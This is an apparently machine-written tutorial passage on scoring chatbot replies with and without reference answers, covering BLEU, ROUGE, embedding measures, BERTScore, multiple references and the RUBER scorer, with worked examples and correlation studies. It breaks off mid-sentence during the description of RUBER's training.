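# Scoring dialogue replies with and without a reference answer

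## What a reply scorer sees and how it is tested

Automatic dialogue evaluation means using a program instead of a person to judge what a conversational system writes. Developers change a chatbot many times, and paying people to rate its replies after every change is slow and expensive. A reply scorer takes one generated reply and returns a number for its quality. Some scorers compare the reply with an answer that people already accept as good, while others use only the conversation to judge it. Researchers have argued about the two approaches since about 2016, first for small chatbots trained on Twitter and now for large language models.

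Task success is an older and firmer test for systems that carry out a task. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) showed how to measure it for an agent that gives train times. The tester gives a user a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano, and writes down the four values that user and agent should exchange: departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time. Afterwards the tester compares the values they did exchange with this key, however they reached them. In the paper's illustration, one agent needs 23 utterances and another needs 10, but both succeed equally. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, applies the same idea to airline and retail databases. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with its expected state and, for some tasks, checks what the agent told the customer. *Towards a Science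 of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) values the benchmark because nobody has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

When two friends decide how to spend an evening, there is no database to check the result against. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, point out that without a defined goal it is unclear which attributes of a conversation to measure. Even where task success can be measured, it is measured once per conversation, so it does not show which reply went wrong. Evaluators of open conversation therefore mostly judge how appropriate each reply is, many by comparing it with a reference. Walker and colleagues had wanted to move away from that method. They objected that a key of reference answers fits one dialogue strategy when many would work, and this objection applies more strongly to open conversation than to dialogues about train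 times.

### The inputs

The context is the conversation up to the reply under judgement, and its last user utterance is the query. A reference reply is one that people know or assume to be good, usually what a human said at that point in a recorded conversation. Scorers differ in which of these they take as input:

- s(reply, reference) compares the reply with the reference and ignores the conversation. BLEU, a count of shared word sequences borrowed from machine translation, works this way.
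- s(context, reply) uses no reference. Most LLM judges, large language models prompted to grade replies, belong here.
- s(context, reply, reference) uses everything.

A reference-based score uses the reference, with or without the context, while a reference-free score uses only the context and the reply. Some scorers, such as RUBER, compute one score of each kind and combine them into a blended score.

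References cost money because people must write and check them, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) note in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They add that many tasks need several references per input because no one wording is best. A live conversation has no reference because nobody has written the right answer to it yet.

One early scorer shows all three sets of inputs in a single formula. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, trained a model called ADEM to predict human ratings of Twitter replies. A neural network turns the context, the reference and the reply into vectors c, r and p, and the score is

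(cᵀMp + rᵀNp − α) / β

where training sets the matrices M and N, and the constants α and β bring the result into the range of the human ratings, 1 to 5. The term with M measures how well the reply fits the context, and the term with N how well it matches the reference. Without the N term the scorer is reference-free. Without the M term it ignores the conversation.

### One context, many acceptable replies

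Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give a representative example in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. One speaker asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. The recorded answer, which is the reference, is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The model's answer is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both are good replies, but they share no words and mean opposite things, and BLEU gives the model's answer a score of zero.

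Scoring a reply by its distance from the reference penalizes valid replies that differ from it. If one speaker suggests a movie, the other can accept, decline, or ask what's on. Measuring meaning more accurately would not solve this problem, because an acceptance does contradict a refusal and would still score poorly against it.

Lowe and colleagues use the same example with the roles swapped, so that the reference accepts and the model declines, and then change the query to ask whether the other person has heard of any good movies recently. The enthusiastic reference still works, but the model's suggestion to do something active no longer does. Because the reply and reference are unchanged, a scorer of the form s(reply, reference) must give the same score in both contexts, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

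Suggesting a movie is an open-ended turn, a point in a conversation where replies with different meanings are acceptable. If the friends have already chosen a film and one asks when it starts, the question is a closed-ended turn, where only one meaning is right. "At eight" and "it's the 8 p.m. showing" are both fine, but a reply that disagrees with a correct reference is wrong, so the scorer only has to recognise paraphrases of the reference.

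*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used the model GPT-4o to sort real user requests to a chatbot by whether they permit one valid response or several. GPT-4o classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended, about three to one. These were short, single requests in English, many of them for creative writing, so the ratio would not hold for every kind of conversation. A much smaller study, described by Deriu and colleagues, also suggests that open-ended turns are common. The study involved a simulated witness built to train soldiers in questioning, and human judges picked the same reply to a given context only about half the time.

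More references help, but Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, consider it infeasible to collect enough to cover the space of good replies.

### Testing a scorer against people

Researchers usually test a scorer by checking whether its scores follow human ratings. Liu and colleagues took 20 contexts from each of two collections and paired each context with five replies, one drawn at random from elsewhere, three from dialogue systems and one from a human writer. Twenty-five volunteers rated every reply from 1 to 5 for how reasonable it was in context. The researchers then computed the correlation between these ratings and each scorer's output.

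Two coefficients are standard. Pearson's measures how close the two sets of numbers come to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the replies. It ranks them once by human rating and once by score, then takes the difference d between each reply's two ranks. For n replies with no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Both correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Here are five invented replies to the movie suggestion, with invented ratings and scores from 1 to 10 from an imaginary scorer that compares each reply with the recorded refusal.

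| Reply | Human rating | Score | Human rank | Scorer's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nah, let's do something active instead." | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sure, what's on?" | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| "Nah." | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| "Let's do that stuff." | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| "My phone is active." | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The ratings average 3 and the scores average 4. Multiplying each rating's distance from its average by the matching distance for the score, then adding the products, gives 12 − 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 14. The squared distances add up to 10 for the ratings and 50 for the scores, so Pearson's coefficient is 14 / √500, or 0.63. The rank differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 12, and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 72/120 = 0.40. Pearson's is higher because it gives a lot of weight to the first reply's very high score, which is deserved. Both coefficients are lowered by one acceptable reply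 that differs from the reference and scores only 1. If it scored 7, Spearman's coefficient would be 1 and Pearson's 0.97.

Whether 0.63 is good depends on how well people agree with one another. Cohen's kappa measures this as (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of cases in which two raters agree and P(E) is the share expected by chance. Two raters who each say "good" half the time will agree on half the replies by chance, so if they agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the rest, and the median kappa among those remaining was about 0.55. They also split the remaining raters at random into two groups and compared the groups' ratings. For the Twitter replies, Spearman's coefficient was 0.95. The two statistics measure different things, but averaging probably explains much of the gap, since one person's quirks have little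 effect on the average rating of a dozen people.

Lowe and colleagues collected a single rating per reply, which is noisier than a panel's average, so a scorer tested against it will look somewhat worse than it is. On their 616 test replies, Pearson's coefficient was 0.363 for ADEM with the context only, 0.360 with the reference only and 0.436 with both, which suggests that the two inputs carry partly different information. The validation set, the data held back for tuning, gives weaker support for this. The coefficients there were 0.355 with the context, 0.404 with the reference and 0.418 with both, so adding the context to the reference gained only 0.014.

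Developers often care less about single replies than about which of several systems is best. To test a scorer for this, they average the ratings and the scores over all of each system's replies and correlate the averages. This raises ADEM's correlation from 0.436 to 0.954. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports a similar jump for METEOR, another word-overlap scorer, from 0.336 to 0.943 on conversations from the TopicalChat collection. Averaging removes noise, but ADEM's figure rests on only four sources of replies, one of them human writers, and METEOR's on five systems. With two systems the coefficient can only be 1 or −1, barring ties, and METEOR got one of each on two such datasets. On a set with 11 systems, its Spearman coefficient was 0.08. A high correlation over a handful of systems is weak evidence, and we can infer little from it about whether the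 scorer can catch a bad reply.

Scores for single replies can also be grouped in different ways. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), on machine translation, distinguishes pooling all the scores from computing a correlation within each input and averaging the results. In dialogue, a pooled correlation can overstate the quality of a scorer that merely gives higher scores in contexts where good replies are easy to produce. Computing the correlation within each context removes that advantage.

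### Accuracy on pairs

LLM judges have made another measure common. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three ways to use such a judge: to grade one text, to choose between two, or to order a longer list. A judge that chooses between two replies gives no grade to correlate, so testers measure its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the reply that people preferred. Ordinary scorers can be tested the same way if the reply with the higher score counts as the choice. The five replies above form ten pairs, and the imaginary scorer orders seven of them correctly, for an accuracy of 0.70. Guessing would get 0.50, so this figure is not comparable with a correlation of 0.70. Testers can also avoid the need for ratings by pairing a correct text with an incorrect one, as *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) does for translations.

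Mehri and colleagues cite evidence that people are more consistent when they rank replies to the same context than when they score each one, which is a practical advantage of using pairs. Correlation can also miss a constant error in a judge's scores. A judge that scores every reply one point lower than the human raters do still correlates perfectly with them, so *Judge's Verdict* (2025) also measures how much judges and human raters agree in their verdicts.

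The standard for a scorer is again how often two people agree. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support dialogue, cites agreement rates from Zheng and colleagues (2023) of about 0.63 when raters may call a tie and about 0.81 when counting only pairs where both raters named a winner. Part of the difference arises because two raters are more likely to agree by chance on two options than on three. The rest comes from leaving out close calls, which are common on open-ended turns. For example, accepting the movie invitation and declining it are equally good replies, so a test that drops ties will tend to drop that pair.

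Jiang and colleagues studied such cases, collecting 25 human ratings for each reply or pair of replies. The scores of LLM judges, including GPT-4o, correlated less strongly with the average human rating when replies were of similar quality or raters disagreed. Some of that drop would occur even if the judge were as precise as before, because any correlation shrinks when the replies differ little in quality. But testing is still a problem when half the raters prefer the refusal and half the acceptance, because there is no majority for a judge to match.

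## Comparing a reply with one or several reference replies

A scorer of the form s(reply, reference) gives a number for how closely a reply resembles a reference. Dialogue researchers borrowed most of their measures for this from other fields, such as BLEU and METEOR from machine translation and ROUGE from summarization. These three count the words that the texts share. Later measures replace each word with a vector, so that "film" can count as close to "movie". The measures define resemblance differently, but all rest on the assumption that a reply is better the more it resembles the reference.

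### Counting shared words

BLEU measures how much of the reply also appears in the reference. An n-gram is a run of n words, and for each n the precision is

pₙ = (n-grams of the reply that match the reference) / (all n-grams of the reply)

An n-gram can match only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a reply that repeats "active" three times earns one match. BLEU-N takes the geometric mean of the precisions up to length N and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

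BLEU-N = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

Here c is the length of the reply and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, the one-word reply "nah" would have a perfect p₁. Recall, the share of the reference that the reply covers, would also penalize such a short reply, but *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* points out that recall is hard to formulate over several references.

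In the movie example, the reference is the recorded refusal, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." It has nine words, as does the model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", so BP is 1. But none of the reply's words occur in the reference, so p₁ is 0/9 and BLEU is zero for every N. By contrast, the reply "Nah, let's do something active instead" shares five of its six words and three of its five word pairs with the reference. It is three words shorter than the reference, so BP = e^(1 − 9/6) = 0.61, and BLEU-2 = 0.61 · √(5/6 · 3/5) = 0.43.

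ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing other words in between. If that sequence has L words, precision is L/c and recall is L/r. The score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to 2L/(c + r). For the reworded refusal, L is 5, so the score is 10/15, or 0.67. The table gives both measures, ignoring punctuation and capitals, for that reply and four others.

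| Reply to the movie suggestion | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nah, let's do something active instead." | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| "Let's do that stuff." | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| "My phone is active." | 0.07 | 0 | 0.15 |
| "Sure, what's on?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"My phone is active" has nothing to do with the invitation, yet one shared word puts it above both acceptances on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L.

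METEOR allows more variation in wording. It pairs identical words first, then words with the same stem (such as "running" and "run"), synonyms and known paraphrases, and combines precision and recall over the pairs. This requires dictionaries and paraphrase tables, which in 2019 existed in full for only five languages (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, *BERTScore*).

BLEU also works poorly on single replies because it multiplies the precisions, so one zero makes the whole score zero, and short replies often share no run of four words with the reference. BLEU's designers meant it for a whole test set, where it adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing. To score one reply, programs usually add a small constant to avoid zeros. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that only four of their examples had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth. They recommend BLEU-2 to anyone who does use BLEU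 on dialogue.

### Comparing word vectors

A word embedding is a vector that stands for a word. A program learns it from the words that tend to appear nearby, so words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine measures how close two directions are:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The simplest measure, embedding average, adds up the vectors of all the words in a sentence and scales the result to length 1. It does this for the reply and the reference, then takes the cosine between the two vectors. A drawback is that common words like "I" and "the" count as much as a specific word like "Turing".

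Vector extrema tries to give informative words more influence. Common words occur in all sorts of surroundings, which pulls their vectors towards zero, while rarer words lie further out. So in each dimension d, the measure keeps only the value furthest from zero among the sentence's words:

e[d] = the largest value in dimension d, if it exceeds the size of the most negative one; otherwise the most negative value

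It then takes the cosine between the reply's vector and the reference's.

Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, objected that this choice is fragile when a sentence has large values of both signs. Suppose that in some dimension the reference's words range from −0.9 to 0.8 and the reply's from −0.8 to 0.9. The ranges are nearly the same, but vector extrema keeps −0.9 for one and 0.9 for the other, which are opposites. RUBER keeps both ends. It puts the maxima of all dimensions in one vector and the minima in another, joins the two end to end, and compares the joined vectors:

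v = [v_max ; v_min], score = cos(v_reference, v_reply)

In this one dimension, the pairs are now (0.8, −0.9) and (0.9, −0.8), with a cosine of 0.99. This measure is the reference-based half of RUBER's blended score, and in the paper's tests it followed human ratings more closely than BLEU or ROUGE did.

Greedy matching never builds a vector for the sentence. It finds the closest word in the reply y for each word in the reference r, averages those cosines, does the same in the other direction, and takes the mean:

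G(r, y) = (1/|r|) Σ_{w in r} max_{v in y} cos(e_w, e_v)

GM = (G(r, y) + G(y, r)) / 2

BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, does much the same with better vectors. In the older measures a word has one vector wherever it appears, so "cool" is the same in "cool weather" and "cool, see you there". BERT, a neural language model, computes a vector for each word, or piece of a word, from the whole sentence around it. With these vectors scaled to length 1, the cosine is just the product of two vectors, and

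R = (1/|r|) Σ_i max_j rᵢ·yⱼ, P = (1/|y|) Σ_j max_i rᵢ·yⱼ, F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference has two words, and their best matches in the reply score 0.7 and 0.9. Recall R is the average, 0.8. If the reply has three words, and their best matches in the reference score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, precision P is 0.7 and F is 0.75.

One optional refinement weights each word by its rarity, calculated as −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. A word found in 1% of them gets a weight of 4.6, and a word found in half of them gets 0.7. The other optional refinement makes the scores easier to read, because even unrelated sentences score fairly high. Zhang and colleagues computed the average score b of a million random pairs, rescaled R to (R − b)/(1 − b), and did the same for P and F. This does not change the ranking of the replies.

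The BERTScore paper gives an example of the error its measure should fix. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". In tests on 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore followed human judgements better than the earlier measures. But in those tasks the source sentence or picture largely determines what a good output has to mean, whereas good replies to an invitation to the cinema can mean quite different things.

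### The measures against human ratings

Liu and colleagues tested the older measures on the 100 Twitter replies their volunteers had rated and on 100 more from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Two of the three dialogue systems in the test retrieved existing replies, one by matching weighted words (TF-IDF) and the other with a neural network called a Dual Encoder. The third, HRED, composed its own sentences. People had written four of every five replies, including the retrieved ones, the human writer's reply and the random one, so the raters were mostly judging whether a fluent sentence belonged in the conversation.

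| Measure | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
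| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With 100 replies, a correlation must reach about 0.2 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. On Twitter, BLEU-2 is well above this threshold and the vector measures are just above it. No measure reaches it on Ubuntu, though a true correlation of 0.2 could easily go undetected in a sample this small. BLEU-2's lead over the other measures on Twitter is also uncertain, because the 95% interval around its correlation of 0.36 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.52.

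Another reason to doubt BLEU-2's lead is that its Spearman correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20, and its Pearson correlation from 0.39 to 0.13, when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the". Those words carry little of a reply's meaning, so much of BLEU-2's apparent success came from something other than meaning. Liu and colleagues suspect that the many replies with a score of zero produced the correlation.

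Reply length also affects the scores. The researchers split the Twitter replies by whether their length was within about six words of the reference's. Average BLEU-1 was 0.17 for the replies of similar length and 0.10 for the others, and BLEU-2 fell from 0.07 to 0.04. METEOR dropped by a smaller but still significant amount. The human ratings fell only from 2.66 to 2.57, a difference well within chance. BLEU drops because a short reply incurs the brevity penalty, while most of the extra words in a long one don't match the reference and so lower the precision. A system can therefore raise its BLEU score by writing replies of typical length, even if they are no better.

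The vector measures were more misleading because they seemed to work. On the full Ubuntu test set, embedding average gave the Dual Encoder 0.650 and the better of two TF-IDF systems 0.571, each with a 95% margin of 0.003. It gave HRED 0.580 and a simpler generator 0.130. The more advanced systems scored higher, as their developers would expect, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. Yet the same measure's correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu was slightly negative. The narrow margins show that the test set was large enough to estimate the average score precisely, not that the score measures quality.

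Two of the paper's Twitter examples help explain the low correlations. In one, the speaker in the reference thanks somebody for information about a stadium's capacity, and the proposed reply is "makes sense. thanks!" People rated it highly, but the vector measures scored it poorly because most of the other words differ. In the other, a sad person has offered to tell a long story. The speaker in the reference has all day to listen, and the proposed reply is "i know, i 'm just so happy for you". People disliked it, but the vector measures scored it well, probably because "i" is repeated and "happy" is close to "welcome". Liu and colleagues conclude that these measures mainly capture whether the reply is on the same topic as the reference.

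They offer two possible reasons for the worse results on Ubuntu. Correct answers there contain specific technical words that the systems seldom produced, and the range of acceptable replies may be wider than on Twitter. Technical words ought to make a reference-based score more reliable, because a reply that names the same command as the right answer is probably right. But when almost no reply contains these words, the score depends only on the ordinary ones.

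### Scoring against several references

If the trouble is that the one recorded reply happens to be a refusal, an obvious remedy is to add an acceptance. The scorer then needs a rule for combining the comparisons. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, keep only the best match:

score(y, R) = max_{r in R} d(y, r)

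where R is the set of references and d any of the measures above. The maximum suits open-ended turns, because a reply has to resemble only one good answer. BLEU's own version for several references is looser. It takes the best match separately for each n-gram, so a reply can collect matches from different references, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length.

Averaging gives quite different results. Vázquez and Torres (2026), in *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks*, trained GPT-2 to write a sentence from a formal description of what to communicate, such as a greeting, and averaged each sentence's scores over all the references for that description. On two collections with varied references, one of customer service and one of health coaching, BLEU and a vector measure called LaBSE both fell with more references. The model's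 "Hello!" got a BLEU score of 0.05 against 25 references, although one of them was "Hello." On E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions whose references all paraphrase the same facts, the scores hardly changed. The comparison is not controlled, since the descriptions with hundreds of references are mostly things like greetings and goodbyes, which may differ from the rest in other ways. But an extra reference can never lower a maximum, while it lowers an average whenever the reply scores worse against it than it did, on average, against the earlier references.

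Even with the maximum, adding a few references does not make word overlap a good measure. Suppose we add "Sure, what's on?" as a second reference for the movie suggestion. The model's enthusiastic reply now shares the word "sure", so its BLEU-1 rises from 0 to 0.11, but its BLEU-2 stays at 0 because it still shares no two-word sequence. References have to cover the acceptable meanings and, for a measure that counts words, many of the acceptable wordings too.

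#### References with human weights

Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *deltaBLEU*, collected extra references without asking anyone to write them. Natural conversations supply only one reply per message, and longer contexts are less likely to recur exactly. So they searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for ones whose message and reply both resembled the original, and took up to 15 replies per context. Many of these replies did not fit their new context, so five people rated each one, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights from −1 to +1.

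In one case, one person says that thunder is scarier outdoors, and the other answers "play in the rain". The original reply, which begins "haha i love listening to thunder!", got a weight of 0.9. "I'm scared of the thunder" got 0.5, and "Ohh i love that song", retrieved from an exchange about music, got −0.2.

deltaBLEU changes the precision so that each matching n-gram counts for the weight of the best reference that contains it:

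pₙ = Σ_g max_{j: g in rⱼ} wⱼ · #(g, y, rⱼ) / Σ_g max_j wⱼ · #(g, y)

The sums run over the n-grams g of the reply, and over all the replies in the test set. #(g, y, rⱼ) is the number of times g matches reference j, and #(g, y) is the number of times it occurs in the reply. Suppose the reply is "i love that song" and these three references are the only ones. All three of the reply's word pairs occur in the references, so p₂ is 1 in ordinary BLEU. In deltaBLEU, "i love" scores 0.9 because it also occurs in the original reply, but "love that" and "that song" score −0.2 each because they occur only in the bad reference. The total is 0.5 out of a possible 3 × 0.9, so p₂ is 0.19.

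The test compared seven systems in twelve pairings, with five raters for each reply. Galley and colleagues used blocks of 100 replies, rather than single replies, to check whether the difference in score between two systems followed the difference in their average ratings. Spearman's correlation was 0.26 for ordinary BLEU with one reference, 0.32 with all the references and 0.48 for deltaBLEU with all of them. Most of the gain therefore came from the ratings of the references, because retrieved replies include bad ones and ordinary BLEU rewards a match with those as much as any other. Ordinary BLEU's correlation rose to 0.34 when it used only references with a weight of at least 0.6. The 0.48 is not comparable with Liu and colleagues' 0.36, since blocks of 100 replies average out most of the noise in single ones.

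#### References that people wrote

Galley and colleagues had questioned having people write extra references for something as subjective as conversation, but Gupta and colleagues did this for the test set of DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations. They asked paid online workers to write four different replies to each of the test set's 6,740 contexts. In a check on 100 contexts, other workers rated 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the original ones.

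For the main test they took 100 contexts with five replies each, four from dialogue systems and one from a person. Five workers rated every reply for appropriateness. These are the Spearman correlations with the original reference alone and with all five references:

| Measure | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
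| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Embedding average | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Every measure improved with several references, and the word-overlap measures went from almost no relation to a weak one. BLEU-2's lead in the Twitter test did not hold on DailyDialog, where it scored only 0.03 with one reference, on five times as many replies.

In a restaurant example, a customer asks for the check and a system answers "sure, i 'll grab it and be right with you." Raters gave this reply full marks, but its BLEU-2 is 0.03 against the recorded reply, "ok, how was everything?" Adding new references, including "i'll get it right away" and "i'll be right back with it", raises the score to 0.33.

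Adding references also corrected BLEU-2's ranking of human replies. With one reference, BLEU-2 placed them below the replies of three of the four systems on the full test set, but with several references they scored 0.16 and the best system scored 0.11. The human replies in this comparison came from the newly written set, so they may have resembled the remaining references partly because the same worker wrote them. Even with several references, vector extrema and greedy matching still scored one system slightly above the human replies.

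Gupta and colleagues also varied the number of references. The correlations rose steeply up to three to five references, then slowly, and levelled off at about eight. They take this to mean that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough. I would be more cautious, because the best correlation with five references was still below 0.3. If coverage were sufficient, the rest of the error would have to come from the similarity measures or the ratings. But the remaining acceptable replies may instead be so varied that one or two more references seldom match any of them. Gupta and colleagues sensibly suggest collecting fewer references for a question like "Would you like to dance?" than for "What did you do yesterday?"

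#### How much the choice of references matters

When each context has only one reference, results can also depend on which reference is used. *References Matter* (2025) studied this in summarization, where some collections have up to eleven human summaries of the same article. It drew references at random, ranked the summarization systems by their scores, repeated this 100 times and compared the rankings. With one reference per article, BLEU and ROUGE rankings from different draws agreed only weakly to moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated. On the largest set of systems, the best-match version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore was with one.

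When the same study scored human summaries against one another, they averaged only 25 to 29 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, although all of them were supposed to be good. I expect replies to an open-ended turn to agree even less, because summaries of one article at least share their subject matter. Using more references improved the correlation with human ratings for summarizers built before large language models, but it made no difference or slightly lowered the correlation for four language models on a different collection.

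The same output can score differently depending on the references used. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), a study of a multilingual benchmark, one annotator's output scored 91.6 against one set of references and 86.7 against another. A second annotator's score changed by two points. The effect was largest in Hindi and Chinese and absent in Swedish, where both reference sets happened to favour the same annotator. A two-point lead on a benchmark with one reference per item may therefore reflect who wrote the references.

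### What references cost and whether they are good

Gupta and colleagues collected four replies per context, nearly 27,000 in total for a test set of 1,000 conversations. Galley and colleagues' workers rated replies instead of writing them. Three workers judged each of about 33,000 exchanges to find suitable starting points. If all 2,114 test contexts got 15 retrieved replies, rating those took about 159,000 further judgements. Others can reuse both datasets for every new system. But a developer who moves to a new domain or language has to collect new annotations, and Liu and colleagues considered this kind of annotation often infeasible in practice.

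Language models can now write references cheaply. *In the Blind* (2026) tried this for translation, using chrF, a measure that counts shared character sequences. On 1,363 passages that also had a human translation, it ranked 30 systems against each kind of reference and compared the rankings with human judgements. Kendall's coefficient, another rank correlation, was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones. However, GPT-5.5 had produced 23% of the machine-made references, and it got the highest chrF score of all systems while human raters placed it eighth. A model that helps to write the references has an advantage because its own output resembles them. Language models also write less varied text than people, so their references may cover fewer of the acceptable answers in open conversation, a concern that *References Matter* raises about summaries.

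Human references have their own faults. *REBEAL* (2026) examined the human translations used as references in a yearly translation competition. In 2022 and 2023, annotators ranked the reference first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the four references across three language pairs ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth. Between 19% and 87% of the reference passages contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. Similarly, in summarization, raters in *References Matter* typically scored language models' summaries above human ones.

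There is less evidence for dialogue. Nearly all the original DailyDialog replies were acceptable (95%, according to the workers), but an acceptable reply need not be the best one. In Galley and colleagues' data, one original reply got a weight of 0.3, while a reply retrieved from a different conversation got 0.8. This matters more as systems improve. A system that writes worse than the person who wrote the reference usually improves by moving closer to the reference. Once it writes better than that person, its best replies have to differ from the reference, which lowers their similarity scores.

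### Why people still use these measures

In a survey of recent summarization papers, *References Matter* found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. It attributes the lasting popularity of such measures to the fact that they are simple, take little compute, transfer easily to other languages and are reproducible. BLEU needs no trained model and will give the same score years later for the same replies, references and settings. A developer can score thousands of replies in seconds to check whether a recent change broke something. A weak correlation on single replies may be tolerable for that purpose, since averaging removes much of the noise, though not a bias towards replies of a certain length.

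References also help measure whether a system can produce different good replies to the same context. The usual reference-free measures count how many different word sequences a system produces, so varied nonsense scores well. Gupta and colleagues instead checked how many of the human references a system's replies came close to. With BLEU-2 as the similarity measure, this correlated at 0.21 with human ratings of diversity, while the word-sequence counts had correlations near zero or slightly negative.

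The best argument for a reference is that it can contain information missing from the conversation. If somebody asks when the film starts, the question doesn't contain the answer, but the reference "It starts at eight" does. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to work better where the content of a reply is already decided and the system only has to phrase it, but they had not tested this. Even there, counting words makes poor use of the information. The correct reply "At eight" has a BLEU-2 of only 0.37 against this reference because it is short, while the wrong reply "It starts at nine" gets 0.71 because BLEU gives "eight" no more weight than "it". A scorer that could identify the important word could use the same reference to reject the wrong time, but a scorer given only the question would have no basis for rating eight above nine.

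## Training a scorer on the context alone with negative sampling

A scorer can work without a reference if it has learned from many conversations what people usually reply. Recorded conversations show which reply followed each message. A program takes these real pairs, makes mismatched ones by attaching replies from elsewhere, and adjusts the scorer until the real pairs score higher. This is called negative sampling, and the mismatched replies are the negatives. It needs no human ratings, whereas ADEM learned from them. The trained scorer has the form s(context, reply), so it can score replies in conversations that have no reference.

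### RUBER's reference-free scorer

RUBER's reference-free half uses only the query as context, not earlier turns. Tao and colleagues trained it on 1.4 million query-reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese forum. It first replaces each word with a vector.

A recurrent network then turns the word vectors into one vector per sentence. It goes through the words in order and updates a state vector h after each one. RUBER uses a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which computes the following for the word vector x at position t:

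g = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

z = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

h̃ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(g ∘ hₜ₋₁) + b₃)

hₜ = (1 − z) ∘ hₜ₋₁ + z ∘ h̃

The model learns the matrices W and U and the vectors b during training. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector h̃ is a proposed new state, made from the current word and part of the old state. The gate g controls how much of the old state goes into the proposal, and z controls how much of the proposal replaces the old state. Where z is 0.1, for example, the new state is 90% old state and 10% proposal. One GRU processes the sentence forwards and another processes it backwards, and RUBER joins their final states into a vector q for the query and a vector r for the reply.

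The scorer next computes a single number from the two vectors, which Tao and colleagues call a quadratic feature:

qᵀMr = Σᵢⱼ qᵢMᵢⱼrⱼ

ADEM has a term of the same form. The learned matrix M can reward a query and a reply that belong together without being alike. Suppose that one entry of q is high when the query asks for a time, and one entry of r is high when the reply names a time. A large value of M for those two entries raises the score of "At eight" as an answer to "When does the film start?" A cosine would probably be low, because the question and the answer have little in common. (In a trained network, single entries are seldom this easy to interpret.)

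Finally, a small neural network takes q, r and the quadratic feature as input. It has a tanh hidden layer and a sigmoid output, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

For each real pair, training draws another reply r⁻ at random and minimizes

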